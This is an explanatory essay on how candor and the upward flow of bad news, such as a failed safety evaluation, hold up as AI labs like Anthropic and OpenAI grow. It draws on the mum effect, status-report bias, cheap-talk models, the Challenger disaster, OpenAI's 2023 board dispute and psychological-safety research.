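# Keeping candor and internal disagreement alive as AI safety organizations grow

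## Candor in AI safety organizations and what growth changes

Candor means saying what one believes to be true and relevant to the work, even when the listener will not like it. AI safety organizations depend heavily on it because much of what they produce is judgment about danger, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon, whether its safeguards hold, or whether it is too soon to train the next one. They include frontier labs with a stated safety mission (frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models), nonprofit research and evaluation groups such as METR, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Candor gets harder in all of them once the staff no longer all know one another.

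Suppose an evaluator at a large lab finds, five days before a launch, that a certain style of prompt gets the model to give usable instructions for something its safeguards should block. The evaluator cannot stop the launch, and tells the lead of the testing team, who asks for a rerun. The lead tells the head of safeguards, who has to judge whether a new filter could fix the problem in time. The head of safeguards tells the executive in charge of safety, who tells the chief executive, who can call off the launch. In each of these four conversations, someone has a respectable reason to wait a day, since the test may be faulty or the filter may work. Each is also an opportunity for the mum effect, psychologists' term for people's tendency to delay, soften or withhold bad news from the person it concerns. At a company of seven people, the evaluator would have told the chief executive directly.

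Information about a failed test may also need to reach people above the chief executive. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its stock market listing, describes a trust whose financially disinterested trustees can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Directors and trustees do not sit in on test runs, so unless they have another source, they learn about a failed test from the executives whose decision they would be reviewing.

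In this subject, voice means raising a concern, suggestion or disagreement at work with someone who could act on it. An evaluator who complains about the failed test to a friend in the sales team is being candid, but that is not voice, because the friend can't do anything about it. Silence means withholding a relevant concern, whether from fear, a sense of futility or the belief that someone else will speak. To managers, a worried team that keeps quiet looks just like a team with nothing to report, which is a large part of why silence is hard to manage. Dissent means open disagreement with a decision or a prevailing view inside the organization.

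Psychological safety is a belief shared by a team's members that they can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error, without punishment or humiliation. Because it is defined at the team level, it can vary widely between teams in the same company. A skip-level leader is two or more levels above an employee. For the evaluator in the example, the nearest skip-level leader is the head of safeguards and the most distant is the chief executive.

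### Errors, broken commitments and disagreements about strategy

Leaders who say they want bad news usually mean several things by it, and a tool that brings in one may not bring in the others.

Errors and incidents include failed tests, misconfigured monitoring systems, and wrong figures in published evaluations. Colleagues can usually check the facts. The person best placed to report an error is often the one who made it, so the main obstacles are embarrassment and inconvenience, and delay is harmful. A quick way to report, a leader who does not punish honest mistakes, and visible repairs afterwards all help.

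Breaches of the organization's own commitments are more awkward to report than ordinary incidents. Frontier labs publish commitments about how they will handle dangerous models, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which covers catastrophic risks from its models. An employee who believes the company has broken such a commitment is in effect accusing someone, quite possibly someone in the management chain that would normally handle the report. These reports therefore need a route around that chain, a written record, and protection from retaliation, meaning adverse treatment for raising a concern. The formal version is a noncompliance report, and its channels differ a good deal from an ordinary incident form.

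There may be no fact that settles a disagreement about strategy. Whether to train a more powerful model, go public, or compete for a particular market depends on forecasts and values, and a leader can understand an objection and still decide against it. An anonymous hotline is close to useless for these disagreements. Written argument, open debate and a reasoned reply from the person who decides are better suited, though some people will leave anyway. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, for Fortune, that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September 2026 over safety concerns and spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

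Staff at a lab could readily report errors even if none of them were willing to tell the chief executive that the strategy is wrong. An incident database with many entries is therefore weak evidence of candor in general.

When a company changes its rules, what would have been a reportable breach can also become a matter of opinion. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its RSP pledge to stop training beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. The company attributed the change to competitive pressure and a lack of regulation, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*, while critics saw a move away from the company's founding identity. Before the change, an employee who learned that training had passed that level without such a guarantee could have reported a breach. Afterwards,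 the employee would have had only an opinion about strategy, which others would have less reason to heed.

### How fast the labs have grown

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. According to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, it grew from 85 people at the start of 2023 to 300 later that year. It had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to the company's registration filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez reported 2,500 in February 2026, and Nolan reported more than 5,000 in late November.

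OpenAI grew on a similar scale, from 375 people in February 2023 to 770 later that year. Palazzolo's organization chart *OpenAI* (2026), which The Information last updated in July, put the staff at roughly 4,500, though that number may be out of date. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that in March the company was planning to nearly double its headcount to 8,000 within the year, which implies it already had more than 4,000 people then.

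METR, the evaluation group Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute are all far smaller than either lab, but their bad news can still have to pass through a large hierarchy. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research and two other outside groups, Goodfire and Transluce, independently evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The protocols provide for a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees and the resolution of disputes. A METR assessor who finds something alarming may need only one conversation to inform everyone who matters at METR, but the finding then has to pass through OpenAI's layers of management.

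The speed of growth matters separately from the size. If Anthropic had 2,500 people in late February 2026 and 5,300 at the end of September, then at least 2,800 had arrived within about seven months, and more if anyone left. By the same reasoning, more than four in five had joined since the end of 2024. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reported in November that the investor Paul Kedrosky had estimated median tenure at roughly nine months. This is an outsider's estimate, but the headcounts make it plausible. A typical employee, then, has been there for less than a year and has seen few colleagues bring bad news to a leader, so it is hard for them to guess how the leader will react. Kedrosky also points out that people who joined at different times may have very different amounts at stake in the company's shares.

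Three former employees and two people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson said the company remains true to its vision. Five people are a small sample of thousands, and former employees may be more critical than those who stayed. Their accounts are a reason to look more closely at how growth might weaken the culture, but they don't show how large the effect is.

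### Pairs, layers and distance from the top

Part of the mechanism is that the number of possible relationships grows much faster than the staff. In a group of *n* people, each person can pair up with *n* − 1 others, and since *n*(*n* − 1) counts every pair twice, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distinct pairs. Fifty people make 1,225 pairs and five thousand make 12,497,500, so when the staff grows a hundredfold, the number of possible relationships grows about ten-thousandfold.

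Layers of management grow much more slowly. If every manager has seven direct reports, there are 7 people one level below the top, 49 two levels below, 343 three levels below, and so on. The number of levels below the top is roughly the base-7 logarithm of *n*, the power to which one must raise 7 to get *n*.

| Organization | Staff | Possible pairs | Levels, at seven reports per manager |
|---|---|---|---|
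| Anthropic's founders, 2021 | 7 | 21 | 1.0 |
| A group of fifty | 50 | 1,225 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic, later in 2023 | 300 | about 45,000 | 2.9 |
| Anthropic, end of 2024 | 940 | about 440,000 | 3.5 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 2,500 | about 3.1 million | 4.0 |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 4,500 | about 10 million | 4.3 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 5,300 | about 14 million | 4.4 |

The last column is a rough guide, since a real company has a whole number of levels. With seven reports per manager, a full pyramid with four levels below the chief executive holds 2,801 people, and anyone hired after that would be on a fifth level. The result also depends on the assumption of seven reports. With fifteen reports per manager, 5,300 people need only about 3.2 levels, and with four they need about 6.2. A lab can therefore flatten its hierarchy by giving each manager more reports, but managers then have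 less time for each person.

Neither column measures lost candor, since most of the 14 million pairs of employees have no reason to speak. The pair count is more useful from one person's perspective. Someone in a group of fifty could spend an hour with each colleague in 49 hours, a little over a working week. At 5,000 people, this would take about two and a half working years, and the staff would change in that time.

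A hundredfold increase in staff, from 50 to 5,000, takes the hierarchy from two levels to a bit over four. If the number of handovers were the whole problem, the larger lab would be only about twice as badly off. But the share of people who deal with the top directly falls much faster. A chief executive with seven direct reports speaks regularly with one in seven of the other staff in a group of 50, and with about one in 700 at 5,000. Everyone else has heard the person who can stop the launch speak, but may never have spoken to them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that expansion has made it nearly impossible to weigh in on every technical and product decision, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported when the company had 2,500 people.

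Formal charts omit some of the informal routes to the top. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman reports to the chief executive, Sam Altman, and by Palazzolo's account spends most of the time writing code. An engineer who works next to Brockman may therefore be only two conversations away from Altman. Early employees tend to have more such routes than recent hires, so two people at the same level probably differ a lot in how easily they can reach the top.

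AI agents also compete for people's attention, which headcount doesn't capture. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, AI agents there were working six hours for every employee hour, counting only interactive sessions. They calculated that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that the median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. More meetings could give people more occasions to speak up, but they could equally leave a manager with no free half hour for a nervous evaluator to raise a concern. We can't tell which from these figures, but a warning now has more competition for attention than the human headcount alone would indicate.

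### Dunbar's number and its critics

People who want a definite size at which an organization stops being a community often cite 150. In *Robin Dunbar Explains Why His 'Number' Still Counts* (2021), the evolutionary psychologist traces the figure to a graph he was looking at about thirty years earlier, which plotted primate species' group size against brain size. Species with larger brains lived in larger groups, and extending the line to the human brain gave a group of 150. Dunbar then found that hunter-gatherer communities, the layer between bands and tribes, were almost exactly that size. The proposed explanation is that keeping track of relationships takes brainpower, so the brain limits how many stable relationships a person can maintain.

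Business managers and software developers often refer to Dunbar's number in their plans, according to The Conversation's *Why we dispute Dunbar's number*. The Swedish Tax Authority reorganized its offices to keep each below 150 employees. Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, remark that this assumes the employees have no family or friends outside work.

Their main objection is statistical. They repeated the extrapolation with larger sets of primate data and with methods that account for similarities between related species. Bayesian models gave average human group sizes between 69 and 109, while generalized least squares gave averages between 16 and 42. The uncertainty was far larger than the gap between the methods. The 95% intervals ran from about 4 to 520 in the Bayesian analyses and from about 2 to 336 in the least squares analyses. For the model they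 considered closest to Dunbar's original hypothesis, the estimate was 69 and the interval ran from 3.8 to 292, which is too wide to help anyone plan an office.

They also point out that the line through the primate data predicts an average group size, while people use 150 as a ceiling. The top of the interval would be a better ceiling, and in nearly every case it is far above 150. Humans also have institutions that other primates lack, such as written records, job titles and agreed procedures, which let people cooperate with colleagues they barely know.

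Defenders of the link between brain size and group size reply that many of the contradictory findings come from conceptual and statistical mistakes. The dispute is unresolved, and the correlation among primates may well be real, but that alone would not justify a rule for AI labs. Even a firm limit of 150 relationships would include relatives and friends, and an employee with a failed test to report needs to trust only one person who can act on it or will reliably pass it to someone who can.

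It is reasonable to expect candor to get harder somewhere between fifty people and several thousand, because the share of staff who know a decision-maker drops steeply over that range. Nobody has established an exact threshold, and the formulas for pairs and layers do not provide one, because both rise smoothly with no jump at 150 or any other number.

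## How bad news gets lost between the bottom and the top

News of a failed test can get lost between an evaluator and a chief executive without anyone lying. One person leaves out the worst detail, and someone further up hears "some issues with the filter" and passes on "minor issues". Psychologists, management researchers and economists have each studied part of this process, though almost never in an AI company.

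### The mum effect

Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the mum effect in 1970, taking the word from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". In their experiment, participants learned that someone called Glen, who was about to arrive, should call home about either good or bad news. They were more likely to pass on the message when the news was good, although all but one conveyed it once Glen prompted them, according to a summary by Vaswani (2014).

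The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* explains that Rosen and Tesser made the situation artificial to remove the ordinary reasons for caution, including the recipient's past treatment of the messenger, any working relationship, and any obvious reward or punishment. People still hesitated to share bad news. An evaluator with a failed test to report has all of those reasons for caution as well.

People can be reluctant to pass on bad news even when they will never meet the recipient. In the 1979 study *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt as if they had been lost. Each carried good or bad news for the addressee, of high or low importance. In every city except Madrid, people returned more of the postcards with good news, but only when the news was important.

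It is less clear why people do this. They may feel guilty about being better off than the recipient, and if so, someone facing the same bad news should find it easier to pass on. They may fear sharing the blame, or they may just not want to upset anyone. *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008) treats concern for a friend's feelings and the messenger's own interest as rival explanations.

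Experiments have produced conflicting evidence about why people hesitate to give bad news. Bond and Anderson found in 1987 that people took longer to give a test-taker a bad result than a good one, but only when the test-taker could see them. That suggests they were worried about how they came across. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* describes a later experiment in which 309 participants had good or bad news for someone contacting them face to face, by text message or by email. They were more reluctant to share bad news, and the channel made no difference. This fits a private fear of distressing the recipient better than a concern with appearances.

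I don't think these results rule out any of the explanations, and different people may well have different reasons. A promise not to punish messengers would reassure someone who fears blame, but it would do little for someone who doesn't want to upset a tired manager. A direct question might help both, as Glen's prompting did. The experiments are good evidence that people hesitate to share bad news, but they mostly concern short encounters between strangers, so they tell us little about how often that hesitation seriously harms an organization.

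### Ambition, trust and status reports

William Read studied the same problem among people with careers at stake. In 1962 he compared managers at three large industrial companies with their own superiors, asking both which problems were giving the subordinate the most trouble. The more a subordinate wanted promotion, the less the two tended to agree, though this relationship was weaker when the subordinate trusted the superior. Read's explanation is that people who want a promotion avoid revealing their difficulties to the person who decides on it. That is a natural reading, but a boss who never listens would produce the same disagreement.

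In 1974, Karlene Roberts and Charles O'Reilly examined three possible reasons subordinates withhold information from a superior: ambition, distrust of the superior, and the superior's influence over their careers. Trust in the superior was most clearly linked to open upward communication. In related experiments, O'Reilly and Roberts found that people were less likely to pass information upward if it was unfavorable, especially if they distrusted the recipient. This trust is close to what later researchers call psychological safety, though it concerns one boss rather than a whole team.

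Software projects are a closer comparison to AI labs, because a project manager must regularly tell an executive whether the work is on track. Jeff Smith and Mark Keil broke the decision to report trouble into steps. A person has to notice the trouble, judge that it ought to be reported, feel personally responsible for reporting it, and then overcome any reluctance. An evaluator who thinks a failed test is probably a fluke stops at the second step, so encouraging them to be brave would not help.

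Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) surveyed project managers for *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*. They estimated that managers wrote biased reports about 60% of the time, and that the bias was twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. By that estimate, roughly 40% of all reports made the project look better than it was, and 20% made it look worse. An executive therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that every project is a little worse than reported, because about one report in five is already too pessimistic.

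In 2009, Iacovou, Thompson and Smith published a survey of several hundred project managers about how they reported to executives. Managers could slant their reports optimistically or pessimistically, but only optimistic bias damaged the quality of reporting. The executive's power, the manager's trust in the executive and the quality of the executive's communication all directly influenced selective reporting. The survey relies on managers' own accounts, and people may not admit to bias or even notice it.

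A safety evaluation before a launch is much like a status report, because there is a deadline and someone senior hopes the result will clear the launch. But an evaluation also leaves logs, and a colleague can rerun it, so I expect less distortion in the raw result than in what someone writes about its meaning.

### How small losses compound

In the 1960s, Gordon Tullock, Anthony Downs and Oliver Williamson worked out how losses like these compound from level to level. In Downs's example, each official passes on half of the information received, so after six handovers only 1/64 of it reaches the top. Williamson applied the idea to instructions traveling downward, with each level carrying out only part of what its superior intended, and used it to explain why firms cannot grow forever.

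The simplest model treats a warning as something that either gets through or doesn't. Let *p* be the probability that each person passes it on, and *k* the number of handovers. If the handovers are independent, the warning reaches the top with probability *p*^*k*. With *p* = 0.8 and five handovers, this is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so about two warnings in three get lost even though each person passes on 80% of those they receive.

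A second route of the same length also fails with probability 1 − *p*^*k*. If the two routes fail independently, both fail with probability (1 − *p*^*k*)^2, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*^*k*)^2, or about 0.55 in this example.

| Chance of passing each handover | One route of five handovers | Two independent routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
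| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

A short second route can help more than another long one. Suppose the evaluator can also go straight to the chief executive, but has only a 50% chance of daring to. Combined with the original route at *p* = 0.8, the chance that the news arrives is 1 − 0.67 × 0.5, or about 0.66. In this example, that is higher than it would be with a second chain of five fairly reliable people.

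The two routes are rarely independent, however. Both usually start with the same evaluator and end with the same executive. If the first and last of the five handovers are shared, the chance that the warning gets through falls from 0.55 to 0.49. People on both routes also face the same launch date, read the same ambiguous test and talk to each other. Each may keep quiet on the assumption that the other has already passed the warning on. At worst, whatever stops the warning on one route always stops it on the other, so the second route adds nothing.

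Nobody has measured *p* at an AI lab, and 0.8 is only an illustration. The model also leaves out that people can try again after a first failure and that executives can go looking for trouble. Downs described how leaders bypass levels, seek overlapping sources and correct for the slant they expect. Managers are supposed to filter, because most odd test results turn out to be nothing, and a chief executive who received all of them would have no time to notice a real problem. A good hierarchy passes on most true alarms and few false ones, which a model with a single *p* cannot represent.

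### Yes men and cheap talk

Two economic models show why braver or more honest staff may not be enough to get bad news to the top.

Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) starts from a problem with paying people for judgment. A manager wants a subordinate to put effort into finding something out, but has no objective way to check the answer. The manager does have a rough opinion, so one way to reward effort is to pay more when the subordinate's report agrees with it. If both are judging the same facts, careful work should on average bring their answers closer.

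A subordinate can often guess what the manager thinks. Suppose an evaluator believes there is a 10% chance that a safeguard will fail and suspects that the head of safeguards would put it at 2%. If good appraisals go to people whose conclusions seem sensible to their manager, the evaluator gains by reporting 6%. The manager then learns less from the report, because it partly repeats the manager's own opinion.

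Prendergast's main result is that stronger rewards bring more effort but also more conformity, so an employer may do better to weaken the link between pay and appraisal to hear honest answers. If pay did not depend on the report at all, the subordinate would have no reason to distort it, but also no financial reason to work hard on it. The incentive to conform shrinks when the manager can check a report against something other than a hunch, such as how the safeguard later performs.

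Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) shows how information can be lost when people want different things, even if pay isn't involved. In its model, an informed sender advises a receiver, who then decides. The advice is "cheap talk", meaning that the sender can say anything without penalty and the receiver can't verify it.

Suppose a team lead knows how serious a problem is on a scale from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely. The executive would want to delay the launch by that many days, while the lead would prefer one day less. If the executive took reports at face value, the lead would report a number one lower than the truth. The executive would expect that and add one back, so the lead would understate the problem further, and exact numbers would soon be useless to the executive.

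In the standard version of the model, where being wrong by two days is four times as bad as being wrong by one, the most informative arrangement has only two messages. The lead reports "serious" above 7 and "not serious" below it, and the executive responds with a delay of 8.5 or 3.5 days. At exactly 7, the lead wants a delay of 6 days, halfway between the two, and so has no reason to prefer either message. The executive can therefore believe the vague report, but would not believe a more precise one.

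Crawford and Sobel's general result is that communication gets less precise as preferences diverge. If the lead in this example wanted the delay to be at least 2.5 days shorter than the executive did, no message would carry any information. There are also always equilibria in which the executive ignores the lead, so shared goals make good communication possible without guaranteeing it.

The two models apply best to judgments that nobody can readily check. A lead who understates the number of failed test runs could be found out, but one who calls the failures "unlikely to matter in practice" runs much less risk. Real reports should be more informative than the models predict, because people also care about honesty for its own sake and have to keep working together. Even so, a lab that ties bonuses to launch dates widens the gap in preferences that makes reports vague.

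### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

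Feynman's evidence doesn't suggest that the managers' number began as an engineer's number and shrank on the way up, though filtering alone could in principle have produced a thousandfold gap. If each of five levels of management cut the estimate it received to a quarter, the total reduction would be a factor of 4^5, or 1,024.

A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets were unmanned, and that for a manned vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

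The engineers also disagreed with one another. For the main engines alone, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, while engineers at NASA's Marshall center estimated it at 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Rocketdyne's estimate was closer to management's 1 in 100,000 than to the consultant's, so rank explains only part of the spread.

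Fear does not explain much of it either. In a lecture on the investigation, Feynman (1987) recalled asking a group of Marshall engineers, with their boss in the room, to write down the chance that an engine failure would stop a flight. They wrote around 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. They were willing to give their estimates when someone asked.

Feynman suggested that the managers might have given their figure to reassure the government and keep the money coming, or might have sincerely believed it, which would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers. I think the most convincing explanation for the gap in the estimates is that managers and engineers judged the risk differently, and the difference lasted because people didn't ask about it. The shuttle program lost two vehicles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers who said 1 in 100 were much closer than the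 managers.

The same differences of judgment affected decisions about individual parts. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring would fail, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman pointed out that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant that something was wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in 1996 that engineers and managers had come to accept the damage together, flight after flight, while largely following the rules. If so, they had less bad news to hide, because they no longer saw the damage as a problem.

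What happened the night before the Challenger launch is a much clearer case of filtering. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, told NASA, their customer, not to launch because cold might keep the O-rings from sealing. NASA's booster managers challenged them, and Thiokol's executives then overruled their own engineers. The warning stopped two levels above the engineers, and the NASA officials who gave final approval did not hear about it. NASA later created a formal procedure for dissent.

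AI labs are worse off than NASA in one respect, because they have no equivalent to its record of 2,900 comparable launches, which could settle an argument about probabilities. An executive's estimate could differ from an evaluator's by a factor of a thousand for years without either of them having to notice.

### From the chief executive to the board

A warning that reaches the chief executive may still have to reach the board. If every route to the board runs through the chief executive, adding routes lower down won't help when the chief executive fails to pass a warning on.

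OpenAI's board decided in 2023 that communication between its chief executive and the board had failed. On November 17, OpenAI (2023) announced that Sam Altman would leave as chief executive because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which it said hindered the board's work. The statement gave no examples. Altman returned five days later.

Directors and executives supplied examples afterwards. According to Fortune (2024), Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, said that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, and accused Altman of withholding information and in some cases lying outright. More came out in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had voiced "extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released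 without any communication to the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Tasha McCauley, who had also voted for the removal, said directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported.

Mira Murati testified that when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman falsely told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip its internal deployment safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026). She checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, found that his account did not match Altman's, and sent the model to the board (techyes, 2026). Murati had a second route to the information because she could ask the supposed source of the clearance.

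Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had prepared a memo describing a "consistent pattern of lying". The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, shows that the memo ran to 52 pages, included screenshots and went to the independent directors. Sutskever testified that many of the screenshots came from Murati, and that he had not sent the memo to Altman because he feared Altman would make the discussions disappear. The directors may have thought the two senior executives' concerns confirmed each other independently, although Sutskever's account rested partly on Murati's.

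Altman disputes the charge. He testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Asked whether he had misled people in business, he answered, "I do not think so" (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). He also doubted that candor was the full reason for his removal and said the board had asked him back the next morning (Daily Journal). He called the removal an "incredible betrayal" for which the board had offered little justification (Quartz, 2026).

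The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's removal for a committee of the new board, examining more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the November statement accurately recounted the old board's reasons, and that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or security. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the directors had acted without conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. OpenAI released only this summary, so outsiders cannot see how the firm weighed particular incidents.

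Many of the witnesses had a stake in the events they described. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats, Murati and Sutskever now run competing companies, and Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the court dismissed Musk's claims, but the lawsuit was about OpenAI's mission and structure, so the outcome doesn't settle whether Altman was candid. I think the testimony is good evidence that directors lacked information they believed they needed, but weaker evidence of intent, on which the accounts conflict. A badly informed board can't do its job, whether the cause is misunderstanding or deception.

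Sutskever had a seat on the board, yet he testified that he considered acting for about a year before the vote, Reuters reported, so distance from the top does not explain the delay. Murati also had serious complaints about Altman, but she wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. Sutskever signed it too, to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). The directors, who had complained that they received too little information, had not told the staff enough to persuade them when they acted.

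## Why people stay silent, and how rank, tenure and team size matter

As Sutskever's hesitation suggests, people can keep quiet even when they have direct access to someone with the power to act. Much of the research on why they do so uses the idea of psychological safety. Its findings about rank, tenure, team size and distance from the leader are separate and don't all point in the same direction, so they don't support a general claim that psychological safety declines as a hierarchy grows.

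### Measuring psychological safety

The usual questionnaire for psychological safety comes from Edmondson (1999), *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, a study of teams at an office furniture manufacturer. Edmondson asked people to rate seven statements about their team on a seven-point scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". One statement is "It is safe to take a risk on this team." Another, "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you," is scored in reverse. A third is about whether members can bring up problems and tough issues. A team's score is the average of its members' answers.

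The company had about 5,000 employees, close to Anthropic's size in late 2026. The 427 people who answered came from 51 teams, ranging from production crews to management teams. Separately, managers who received each team's work rated how well the team performed and how much it learned. Learning here means things like asking for help, seeking feedback and reviewing the team's own work.

Teams that felt safer also reported more learning behavior, with a correlation of 0.80. The correlation was 0.60 when the outside managers rated the learning instead, and 0.47 between safety and the managers' ratings of performance. Squaring these correlations shows that safety statistically accounts for 64%, 36% and 22% of the differences between teams. People who like their team may rate it higher on every question, so the lower figures are probably more trustworthy. But outsiders also see less of what a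 team does, which would itself lower the correlations.

The most relevant result for a growing lab may be that team membership accounted for roughly 39% of the variation in individual answers about safety, so a big organization can evidently contain safe teams.

A survey taken at one point in time can't show whether psychological safety leads to learning or learning leads to safety. Edmondson thought that each probably reinforces the other, because people who take a risk and aren't punished feel safer the next time. She also found that members of teams with little safety tended to keep their worries to themselves, so nobody dealt with the problems, and some planned to leave.

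Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, pooled 136 independent samples covering more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups. According to a summary of their work in State of Michigan's *Questions about Psychological Safety Answered*, support from colleagues and a clear understanding of one's job may both help build psychological safety. A lab that reorganizes every few months will struggle to give people a clear understanding of their jobs.

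Pooling studies reduces the role of chance but doesn't correct a weakness they share. All 217 studies in a later review, *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety*, relied on self-report, and none observed behavior. We therefore know much more about how safe people say they feel than about what they do when they have bad news.

### Rank

Intensive care is a good place to look for effects of rank because everyone knows who outranks whom. *Making it safe* (Nembhard and Edmondson, 2006) surveyed 1,440 staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units in the United States and Canada, using four questions adapted from the 1999 scale. Physicians felt safer than nurses, who felt slightly safer than respiratory therapists.

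The correlation between being a physician and feeling safe was only 0.14, partly because physicians made up just 8% of the sample. It implies that physicians scored about half a point higher than others on the seven-point scale, or half the standard deviation between individuals. That gap matters, but many nurses must have felt safer than many physicians.

In some units, physicians and nurses felt about equally safe, while in others physicians felt much safer. Nembhard and Edmondson linked this variation to "leader inclusiveness", meaning words and deeds that invite and appreciate other people's contributions. Nurses and other non-physicians rated the physicians in charge on this, including whether they asked for input from other professions. Where the ratings were high, lower-ranking staff felt nearly as safe as the physicians. Across the 23 units, inclusiveness accounted for 55% of the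 differences in how safe staff felt on average.

That figure probably overstates the benefit of inclusive leadership. The people who rated the leaders also supplied most of the answers about safety, so a unit where everyone gets on would score well on both. Fewer than half of the staff contacted took part. The study also didn't test whether training leaders to be more inclusive raised safety, so it is only a sensible guess that inclusiveness leads to safety rather than the other way round.

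They argue that leaders need to both invite opinions and show appreciation for them. People who aren't invited to speak go on assuming that nobody wants their opinion, and those who do speak won't do so again if nobody appreciates it. If an executive asks for objections at a launch meeting and then sighs at the first one, people will probably raise fewer at the next meeting.

Rank works differently at an AI lab than in a hospital, because an evaluator can hope to become head of safeguards, while nurses seldom become physicians. William Read's study of industrial managers suggests that hoping for promotion gives people another reason to hide their difficulties. Labs also have informal ranks. An early employee with a famous paper may feel freer to object than a recently hired manager who is formally more senior.

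### Tenure and fast hiring

In *Paradise Lost (and Restored?)*, Bransby, Kerrissey and Edmondson (2025) tracked the answers of more than 10,000 healthcare workers over time. They found that people with less than a year of tenure felt safer than longer-serving colleagues, but lost that advantage as they stayed on.

They attribute this to a grace period in which colleagues expect newcomers to ask basic questions. A year later, the same question can look like incompetence. Newcomers' sense of safety fell less in departments where people generally felt safe. As tenure grew, the department's climate explained less of the difference in how safe people felt, and individual factors explained more. If that holds elsewhere, leaders' influence over how safe someone feels is greatest early on.

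Other studies found mixed results on tenure. In the neonatal units, people who had worked in their current unit for five to ten years felt safer than others, as did people with longer careers in neonatal care. In the furniture company, time on the team made no clear difference once Edmondson allowed for coaching and support. Both studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether people came to feel safer or the unhappiest had left. Data that track people over time are better evidence on this point, but the healthcare data covered 2017 to 2021, according to Paramaguru, a policy adviser at the British human resources body CIPD, so they include the worst of the Covid-19 pandemic. Hospital staff may have felt less safe for reasons unrelated to tenure.

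None of these studies looked at a fast-growing lab, so applying them to one is an inference. If a company doubles its staff in a year, at least half of its people have been there less than a year, and the share is higher if it also replaced people who left. More generally, when staff grows by a factor of *g* in a year, at least 1 − 1/*g* of them are new. Anthropic more than doubled in about seven months of 2026, so by the end of that period most of its staff had joined during it.

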